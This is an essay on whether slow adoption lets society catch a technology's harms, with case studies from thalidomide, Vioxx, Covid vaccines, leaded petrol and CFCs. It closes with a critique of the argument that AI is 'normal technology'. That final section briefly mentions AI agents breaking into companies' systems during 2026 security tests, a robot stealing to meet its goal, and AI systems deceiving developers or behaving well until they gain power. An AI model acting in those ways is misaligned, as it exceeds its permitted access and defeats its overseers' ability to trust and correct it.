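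This harm was much harder to trace than the elixir's. Thalidomide damages an embryo only between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, so most people who took it were in no danger of this injury. The damage usually became visible at birth, about eight months later. Doctors considered inherited disease, pollution and nuclear tests as causes before Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the drug in 1961. Companies stopped selling it in Britain that November and in most other countries by 1962, more than four years after it first went on sale. Women who had taken it in the last weeks before its withdrawal could still give birth to affected children as late as the following summer.

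In the United States, the FDA doctor Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide despite pressure. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in patients elsewhere and about the drug's effects in pregnancy. The 1938 law allowed her to withhold approval until the company answered her questions. While it tried, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused birth defects. The delay protected Americans partly because people in other countries were already taking the drug. Animal tests could have revealed the danger sooner, but only in the right species, since mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys.

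According to *Orphans in the Market*, the 1938 law also had a gap that let companies distribute unapproved drugs freely to qualified investigators if they labelled them as experimental. The company seeking approval for thalidomide supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors this way, and some American children were affected too.

Senator Estes Kefauver was already promoting a drug bill, partly to lower prices, but it lacked support. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress dropped most of the measures on price competition and passed a revised version, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, in October 1962. The law gave the FDA control over clinical trials and required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. But thalidomide worked as a sedative, so proof of effectiveness alone would not have kept it off the market. The effectiveness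 requirement later became the main target of economists who thought drug regulation was too slow.

### How clinical trials limit exposure

In clinical trials, a company releases a drug in stages, giving it to a few people first and to more only after checking the results. The table uses the typical figures from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
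|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | 25% to 30% |
| 4, after approval | Several thousand | – | – |

Multiplying the percentages gives a rough success rate of 6% or 7% for drugs that enter phase 1. Many of the others fail because they do not work, and companies stop some because of side effects. If a drug fails in phase 1, usually no more than about 100 people have taken it.

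The weakness of this system is that even a phase 3 trial is small compared with the number of people who may later take the drug. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* users has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out a smaller risk. If half of the 3,000 people in a trial take a placebo, the limit rises to 1 in 500.

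A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 users has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. The next table gives this chance for other numbers of users. Three of those numbers come from *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), which examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023.

| People who took the drug | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 | Harm to 1 in 100,000 |
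|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (median for rare-disease drugs) | 28% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,787 (median for other drugs) | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 9,772 (median for vaccines) | Over 99% | 62% | 9% |
| 30,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Regulators do not expect trials to find every danger. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on drugs for long-term use, says that trials are not expected to describe reactions rarer than 1 in 1,000. It recommends that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of 100 people has a serious reaction in a year, the yearly risk could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. The guideline recommends larger or longer studies when there is specific reason to expect late or rare harms.

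Bouwman and colleagues found that only 54% of drugs for common long-term conditions met the six-month recommendation. The true share may be considerably higher, because the public documents gave no six-month figure for another 37%. The typical number of people who took a new medicine before approval fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally fewer than 900 from 2017 onward. Much of this fall probably reflects the growing share of medicines for rare diseases, which have few patients to test. According to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, the median for other medicines was 1,708 in 2000 to 2010, slightly lower than in the later period.

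### Problems found after approval

After approval, the number of people taking a drug can grow from a few thousand to millions within a few years, so much of what doctors learn about its rarer harms comes from ordinary use. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (reported in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the medicines had at least one significant safety problem. The FDA or the manufacturers took 123 actions: three withdrawals, 59 public safety notices and 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on a drug's label.

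The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Healio (2017), and half of the first actions came between 2.5 and 6 years. Actions were nearly four times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for a comparison group, and about twice as frequent for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. The 4.2 years are counted from approval rather than from the first injury, so they don't measure how long it took to respond to harm. An action doesn't prove that the original approval was wrong, and in most cases doctors could keep prescribing the drug with a new warning.

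Faster approval may leave more safety problems to discover later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, usually before there was proof that they helped patients live longer. It found later safety actions for 69% of them, at a median of 2.2 years. The gap between this and Downing's 32% is not evidence of a doubled risk, because the 69% includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label, which Downing's team did not count. The 52 drugs had only six new boxed warnings, four safety notices and two withdrawals, which together affected at most 23% of them. Downing's team did find more safety actions among drugs with accelerated approval, which gives the concern some support.

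### Vioxx

A dangerous drug can stay on the market for years after approval, as the painkiller Vioxx did. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it on September 30, 2004, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, more than 84 million people worldwide had used it, according to Merck figures reported by Michigan Public (2004), and 2 million were still taking it.

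In testimony to a Senate committee, the FDA drug-safety scientist David Graham (2004) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got this range by applying the risks in two Merck trials to American use of the drug. He thought that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000. A study he had conducted with the health provider Kaiser Permanente gave nearly 28,000 cases, a figure he called extremely conservative. These figures are estimates because no doctor can tell whether Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack.

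This harm was not rare in the sense of the rule of three. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so even a doubling of the risk can look like bad luck unless researchers compare large groups. In November 2000, a Merck trial reported five times as many heart attacks among patients taking a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the second group. For Vioxx to be harmless, however, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which combined the available studies, put naproxen's protective effect at only about 14%. (Rofecoxib is the drug's generic name.)

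The same analysis found that, by the end of 2000, trials with 20,742 patients already showed that Vioxx more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. The plausible range was wide, from a 22% increase to more than a fourfold one, but the analysis concluded that Merck or regulators should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Vioxx stayed on sale for another 45 months, 70% of its time on the market. If Americans had used it at a constant rate, 62,000 to 98,000 of Graham's estimated cases would have occurred in those months.

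The combined analysis found little sign that the risk depended on how long a trial lasted. Some reports had suggested that the danger developed slowly, because the trial that led to the withdrawal showed a clear difference only after 18 months of use. But it may have taken that long simply because there were few heart attacks to compare. Much of the delay therefore came from how people interpreted the evidence and responded to it, as with overhead wires and cars.

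Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and he said it demanded 95% certainty of harm before accepting that there was a problem. He was in a bitter dispute with his managers at the time, so his account of their motives is one-sided. The FDA changed the Vioxx label about 18 months after the trial results came out, but Graham found that the change did not affect high-dose prescriptions. He also pointed to the diabetes drug Rezulin, which could destroy the liver. It stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000, more than two years after its withdrawal in Britain.

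Slowing the spread of a drug after approval can reduce such harms. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, proposed banning advertisements to the public for a new drug's first two years, since advertising had persuaded hundreds of thousands of patients to ask for Vioxx. Doctors could still prescribe the drug to patients who needed it. For Vioxx, the ban would have lasted until May 2001, about six months after the alarming trial results. It would have reduced the number of early users, but regulators would still have had to respond before it ended.

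### The cost of delay

Patients may suffer or die while they wait for a new medicine that could help them. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later studied car safety rules, examined the effects of the 1962 amendments. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay strongly critical of slow approval, he found in 1973 that the amendments had not measurably made drugs safer but had greatly slowed the introduction of new ones, leaving consumers worse off overall. In 1974, the pharmacologist William Wardell used the term "drug lag" for the later arrival of new medicines in the United States than in other developed countries, including Britain.

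The argument is strongest for fatal diseases with no good treatment. In a standard trial, regulators accept only a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. The essay cites an analysis that puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 24% to 28%, because a dying patient loses much more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. Regulators may also be too cautious because the public can see the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can identify the people an unapproved drug would have saved.

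Defenders of the system reply that a drug that arrives early may not help anyone. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives two examples. The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. The drug could have life-threatening side effects, and a later trial did not show that it helped patients live longer. The FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in 2011. Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature births, was on the market from 2011 until 2023, when the FDA withdrew approval because a further trial had found no meaningful benefit. In both cases patients took risks for years without good evidence of benefit. Another weakness of Peltzman's comparison is that new drugs also became scarcer in other countries in the 1960s, so the American law can't explain the whole decline.

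Neither side is right about every medicine. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of containing a danger that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed it, and a one-year trial would certainly find it. The trial would save 500 lives on average. If the drug would save 1,000 people a year, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. If the drug is a sedative or painkiller similar to those already available, waiting causes few deaths or none. Thalidomide and Vioxx were closer to the second kind of drug.

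Regulators now make some of these distinctions. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 had a special designation, such as one for rare diseases, or went through a faster approval process. The drug lag of the early 1970s is therefore a poor guide to how long patients wait today.

### Covid-19 vaccines

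The Covid-19 vaccines tested whether quick detection could replace slow adoption. Companies developed them in less than a year by running some trial phases at the same time and manufacturing doses before they knew the results, but they still ran large trials. Pfizer's main trial included about 43,000 people, far more than most drug trials, and half of them received the vaccine. By the rule of three, if none of the vaccinated people had a particular reaction, the trial could rule out that it affected more than about 1 in 7,000 people. The FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, because most serious reactions to earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks.

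Britain began giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to the public on January 4, 2021. By March, doctors in several European countries had reported patients with an unusual combination of blood clots and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Denmark and other countries paused the vaccine, and on April 7 European regulators concluded that it probably caused the condition. They had received 222 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen among about 34 million vaccinated people, or roughly 1 in 150,000. A trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people would have had only about a 12% chance of including at least one such case.

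American officials responded even faster to clots in people who had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They recommended a pause on April 13, about six weeks after the first public doses, because of six cases among 6.8 million doses. A man in the company's trial had also developed a clot in the brain, but one case was not enough to establish the cause.

Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took a little longer to confirm. Israeli officials reported cases in the spring of 2021, and the FDA added a warning in June, by which time young people had received about 52 million doses. Among American males aged 12 to 29, there were about 41 reported cases per million second doses, and most patients recovered quickly.

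Two kinds of monitoring made this possible. In passive monitoring, doctors and patients report suspected reactions. These reports can reveal an unusual illness but can't reliably show how common it is. In active monitoring, researchers search the medical records of a known population for illnesses after vaccination. The American Vaccine Safety Datalink did this every week for about 12 million people. Doctors' reports gave the first warning of the clots, and searches of medical records helped measure the risk of heart inflammation.

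Slower vaccination would have exposed fewer people before these discoveries. Six or seven of the first million people to receive the AstraZeneca vaccine would have been expected to develop the clots, which might have been enough cases to reveal the risk. But Covid-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. Vaccines could have prevented only some of those deaths, because doses took time to produce and distribute. Still, pausing the whole vaccination programme for even a few weeks would probably have caused far more deaths than the clots did.

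Quick detection could replace slow adoption here because the harm appeared within days or weeks, the clots were unusual, and clinics had recorded who received which vaccine and when. Governments could also respond without stopping vaccination. Many restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine to older people, who were in much more danger from Covid-19, and gave younger people a different one. This would not have worked for a harm that took two years to appear, because by then about two-thirds of the world's population had received at least one dose.

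The earlier trials also made it much safer to vaccinate people quickly. If a serious reaction had affected 1 in 1,000 people, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 would have included about 20 cases on average. Without trials, the same reaction could have injured 34,000 people by the time European regulators reached their conclusion about the clots.

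## Slow adoption that failed to prevent harm

The clots caused by some Covid-19 vaccines appeared within weeks, but cigarettes, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) did damage that took decades to appear or to trace. Although people had far longer to learn about these products than about a new vaccine, they took effective action only after the products were in general use.

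The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos and CFCs, and a second volume adds leaded petrol. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, when authorities acted, and what resulted from their action or inaction. According to the closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the gap between warning and effective action was often many years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. Few authorities monitored the hazards systematically. The editors suppose that officials expected evidence of any harm to emerge by itself, in time to correct the harm, and the slow-adoption explanation relies on the same expectation.

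| Technology | First use | First credible warning | Effective action | Estimated toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made cigarettes | 1880s | 1939 | From 1962–64 | About 100 million deaths from tobacco in the 20th century |
| Asbestos | About the 1850s | 1898 | 1998–99 | 250,000 to 400,000 cancers forecast in western Europe over 35 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 (United States) to 2021 (worldwide) | Much of the 824 million IQ points that Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead |
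| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | Additional skin cancers and cataracts, with no reliable count |

### Cigarettes

In 1880 the American James Bonsack patented a machine that could make 120,000 cigarettes in ten hours. American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007). This eightyfold increase took 63 years, so use doubled only about once a decade.

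Lung cancer developed even more slowly. Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, estimates that up to 50 years passed between when young men took up smoking and when researchers could measure the main damage in middle age. If use doubles every ten years, it grows 32-fold in 50 years. The lung cancer death rate among American men rose from 4.9 per 100,000 in 1930 to 75.6 in 1990, according to *Tobacco Use* (1999). It was still near its peak almost three decades after cigarette sales began to fall.

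Gradual adoption also produced misleading evidence. Women took up smoking a decade or two after men. A study of a million Americans that began in 1959 found a much higher risk of disease among men who smoked, but not among women who smoked, most of whom had started after their early teens. Tobacco companies cited this difference as evidence that smoking did not cause disease. Lung cancer deaths among American women did not peak until about 2005.

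The physician Isaac Adler suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1912, according to *Maintaining momentum*. German researchers found stronger evidence in 1939 and 1943 by comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy people, but few scientists elsewhere read their work, partly because of the war. In Britain, lung cancer among men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945, and doctors at first thought they were getting better at diagnosing it. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that Sir Ernest Kennaway's research pointed to cigarettes but had little influence, because few people then accepted statistical correlations as evidence of a cause.

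Opinion began to change after 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a larger comparison of patients. They then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that those who smoked at least 35 cigarettes a day were 40 times as likely to die of lung cancer as non-smokers. Tracing the harm therefore required both a statistical method that doctors trusted and enough years of smoking.

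Smoking began to decline steadily around the time of official reports in Britain in 1962 and the United States in 1964, but 34 million Americans still smoked in 2017. People who quit before 40 avoid nearly all the added risk of death, but nicotine is addictive and many can't stop. The manufacturers' own correction, filters with small holes, did not work. The filters lowered the tar that testing machines measured, but smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers and inhaled more deeply. Jha attributes about 41 million deaths in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020 to smoking. Nearly all of these deaths came after the danger was known, though many of the victims had started smoking before then.

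### Asbestos

Manufacturers began using asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral, in about the 1850s. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and had injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use there, in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. By then, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

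The European Environment Agency cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. *The Precautionary Principle*, an article by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, gives a higher figure of 500,000 deaths in six countries by 2029.

Inspectors traced some of the harm early because factory workers breathed thick dust in one place. They could not yet know how many people would develop cancer decades later. Researchers already knew how to monitor the health of a workforce and could have found out sooner. But nobody monitored these workers systematically, despite calls for studies of workers' deaths between 1898 and the 1920s.

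In the hundred years between Deane's report and the ban, Britain did take some action, introducing dust controls for some asbestos factories in 1931. These rules did little for the builders and shipyard workers who cut and fitted the finished products, and asbestos use continued to grow for decades. A ban also leaves in place the asbestos already in roofs, pipes and boilers, where it can still endanger anyone who repairs or demolishes them.

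### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922, the year before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Midgley replied that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, though he admitted that nobody had done experiments.

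In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of each other, and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. At the conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed the danger.

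Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of public use should already have revealed any poisonings. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. Like the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, he took the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. But low-level lead poisoning is slow and has no obvious symptoms, so the lack of a disaster after 27 months was almost as likely if leaded petrol was dangerous as if it was safe, and should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

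Ethyl suspended sales while a government committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure and wider use might change that finding and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of the additive.

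The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless. He later found lead in farmers outside Mexico City and drew the same conclusion. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too. He and his colleagues used sources such as old ice and ancient mummies to estimate that modern people had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as their pre-industrial ancestors. The early years of a technology are the best time to compare exposed and unexposed people, because plenty of people have not yet been exposed, but researchers missed that chance with leaded petrol.

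Leaded petrol spread quickly in the United States. It made up at least 70% of petrol by 1937, only 14 years after it went on sale, because drivers could use it in the cars they had and buy it from existing pumps. The harm built up more gradually, because exposure kept growing for decades as people drove more. Americans drove nearly five times as many miles in 1972 as in 1937.

Another technology, the catalytic converter, helped to end the use of leaded petrol. Lead ruins converters, and in 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit them to reduce other pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and the courts eventually upheld the order after the industry sued. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead by 37%. Exposure fell fairly quickly, but the damage to children's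 brains is mostly permanent.

Leaded petrol had left the American market by 1986, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. But 117 countries still used it in 2002, and Algeria became the last to stop selling it for road vehicles in July 2021, as UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) records. Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The estimate includes lead from paint and other sources as well as petrol. There were no national blood tests before 1976, so the figures for children before then are projected from petrol consumption. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, conclude that at least half the world's people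 in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would warrant action today. UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That number also comes from a model and is much less certain than the fall in blood lead.

### CFCs

Refrigerator makers began using CFCs in about 1930 because they were safer than the toxic or flammable gases they replaced. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so its loss causes more skin cancers and cataracts. Sunlight causes some cases even with an intact ozone layer, so nobody can tell which cases are due to CFCs, and their total number can only be estimated with a model.

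The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for 44 years. The European Environment Agency treats their proposal that year as the first signal for action but acknowledges that scientists may have missed earlier clues. Studying the people who used CFCs would not have revealed the danger, because the damage a spray can did to the ozone layer affected its owner no more than anyone else.

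Governments responded much more quickly to CFCs than to the other three products. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1977, eight years before Joe Farman and his colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to phase it out. But CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly.

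Gradual adoption probably helped here. The discovery came from atmospheric chemistry, so using more spray cans would probably not have led to it much sooner. Each year of lower use before 1974 meant there was less chlorine in the stratosphere when people found out what it was doing. This is learning by waiting, the case in which the economic models most strongly support delay.

### How well Collingridge's dilemma fits

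Cigarettes fit Collingridge's dilemma well, because people learned of the harm only when change had become hard. By 1950, when the evidence became convincing, Americans smoked an average of ten cigarettes a day and many were addicted. CFCs fit only in part. Nobody knew of the danger for 44 years, but manufacturers could still switch to other chemicals once they learned of it.

Leaded petrol fits badly with the idea that slow adoption makes technology safer. By 1925, only two years after it went on sale, several leading scientists had described the danger and sales had stopped. Petrol mixed with alcohol was an alternative, which Midgley himself had promoted in 1921. A government test in 1933 found that a 20% alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Alcohol was more expensive, and Needleman and Gee say it would probably have been much less profitable for the companies.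 Abandoning lead would have been far easier in 1925 than in 1937, when most American petrol contained it and Ethyl controlled which dealers could buy its additive.

Whether people "knew" of the harm in 1925 depends on how much evidence they required. Several doctors at the conference wanted Ethyl to prove that leaded petrol was safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. No law required proof of safety, so the uncertainty favoured Ethyl. Congress began requiring such proof for new medicines in 1938. People who act on a well-founded suspicion have more time before change becomes difficult than people who wait for proof.

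Companies have reasons to ask for more proof. Le Menestrel and Rode find in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that economic motives often explain why firms ignored early signs of harm. Governments are under similar pressure, because prevention imposes immediate costs on identifiable firms, while the harm from inaction comes later and is spread among many people.

### How the agency chose its cases

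Acting on suspicion also means acting on some warnings that turn out to be wrong, and *Late lessons* is a poor guide to how often that happens. Every case in the first volume is a "false negative", a hazard that authorities had wrongly thought harmless. Most of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and a co-author of the asbestos chapter had helped set up the first register of an asbestos cancer. The editors disclosed this and said they had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but had received no suitable ones.

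Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and accepted only four as needless: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and another third unresolved. They concluded that fear of false alarms was misplaced.

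That conclusion is too strong. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve government regulation and later evidence that gave "high confidence" of no risk. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, so whether a rule was unnecessary can remain unresolved for decades. The definition also leaves out mistaken warnings that no government acted on, such as a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. An official in 1925 needed to know how often warnings like Henderson's were right, which can't be worked out from a count of mistaken regulations. If one such warning in 20 was right, acting on all of them would have meant 19 needless restrictions for every real hazard. This might still be worthwhile to prevent something as harmful as leaded petrol, but acting on a false alarm can also do harm, as it did when the swine flu programme caused some deaths.

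*Late lessons* is therefore good evidence that decades of use can pass without a correction, but not of how often they do.

### Nuclear weapons

The danger of nuclear weapons did not depend on wide adoption. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima 21 days later and another on Nagasaki three days after that. Estimates of deaths by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Only one country had the weapon, and it had made only a few. The harm was immediate and its cause obvious, but the two bombings had already killed more people than had died on American roads in any three years up to then.

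In June 1945 a group of bomb project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, advised the government not to use the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it. More time between the test and the first use might have given this advice a better chance of being followed, but a slower spread of the bomb to other countries would not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

The number of owners has mattered more since then. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons, partly because bomb material is so hard to make and partly because most countries joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Having few owners limits how many governments can start a nuclear war, but it does not limit the damage that one owner can do. The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads.

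### The cases compared

The table compares these technologies, and those in the earlier sections, against the five conditions for slow adoption to make a technology safer.

| Technology | Harm grows with use | Harm shows early | Cause is traceable | Use is reversible | Response outpaces adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only early on | Yes for fires, no for shocks |
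| Cars | Yes | Yes for crashes | Yes for crashes | Only early on | No |
| Medicines | Yes | Common harms only | Often, but not for Vioxx | Usually | Sometimes |
| Cigarettes | Yes | No | Not until about 1950 | Partly, because of addiction | No |
| Asbestos | Yes | Lung damage yes, cancer no | Yes in factories | No, it stays in buildings | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | In factory workers only | Not once everyone was exposed | Yes, but not the damage | No |
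| CFCs | Yes | No | Not until 1974 | Yes, but recovery is slow | No, but fast after 1974 |
| Nuclear weapons | Only weakly | Yes | Yes | Not so far | No |

These entries are judgements, and some depend on which harm one considers. Cars would look more like cigarettes if the table covered air pollution instead of crashes. The last column has the most failures, for more than one reason. Nobody could respond to the harm from CFCs because nobody knew of it. People knew of at least some of the harm from cars and asbestos for decades but did too little about it, so more time alone would not have been enough.

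A table like this can't show how often slow adoption works. People write histories of disasters, but rarely of a faulty heater that a manufacturer corrected after a few fires. Small, early corrections like this one are the best examples of the slow-adoption explanation, but the least likely to appear in a list of famous cases.

The opposite bias is harder to correct. The table could include only harmful technologies that humanity survived, however likely extinction had been, because otherwise nobody would be here to study them. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about harms on the scale of road deaths or lead poisoning but very little about the largest ones.

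CFCs could have come closer to that limit. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that the world would then have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Manufacturers had not chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer, so it was partly luck that people had time to discover the danger.

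## The argument that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow AI's adoption where a mistake could kill or jail someone. This is a more dependable reason than luck to expect time to correct AI's faults. If they are right, AI will spread most slowly in the uses where delay is most valuable, as the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would choose.

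Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as they do of other tools, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects machines that can eventually replace people in much of what they do.

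### Speed limits at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a better model changes little until someone builds a useful product with it and people change how they work. They also suspect that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, which could slow invention, but their argument does not depend on this.

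Innovation is slower where mistakes are dangerous because a system that can usually do a task may still fail too often to do it alone. Developers have to make it more reliable partly by learning from real use, and they can't expand that use freely when errors injure people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved by repetition, but it took more than two decades for engineers to use data from each round of driving to improve the software and then try it in harder conditions.

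Suppose a car company wants no more serious accidents in each round of testing than in the one before. It can then increase its mileage only as fast as the accident rate per mile falls. If each round takes a year and halves the rate, the company can double its mileage every year and needs ten years to increase it a thousandfold. If each round cuts the rate to a tenth, it needs only three years. How fast the company can expand therefore depends on how much its engineers learn from each round and how many accidents it will tolerate.

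In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two more delays, which diffusion adds. Users have to learn what a product is good for, which takes time but happens fairly predictably. Organisations and laws also have to change, as factories had to for electricity, and that may not happen for decades even when the benefits are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so one hospital can't simply copy what another has learned about using AI.

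### What the argument leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, so they give little weight to the speed of invention. The assumption fails for harms that occur before release, such as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

They also exclude military AI, because much of it is classified and armies compete differently from companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply, names the military, governments and AI companies as the three groups whose use of AI matters most. Slow adoption by hospitals would do little to protect people from any of these groups.

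Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption helps even with misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with more important work. This protects people better from a system that fails early and openly than from one that behaves well only until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems can deceive their developers, but they regard this as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can address.

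Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety depends mainly on such controls. In the guide, they say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. A reader could agree that AI will take decades to transform the economy and still doubt that people will use those decades to make it safe.

### Predictions about individuals

In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them. Courts use it to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and child protection agencies use it to assess whether a child is at risk. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods, typically a regression on a few facts about the person. None used a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI adoption in these fields lags decades behind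 innovation, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety.

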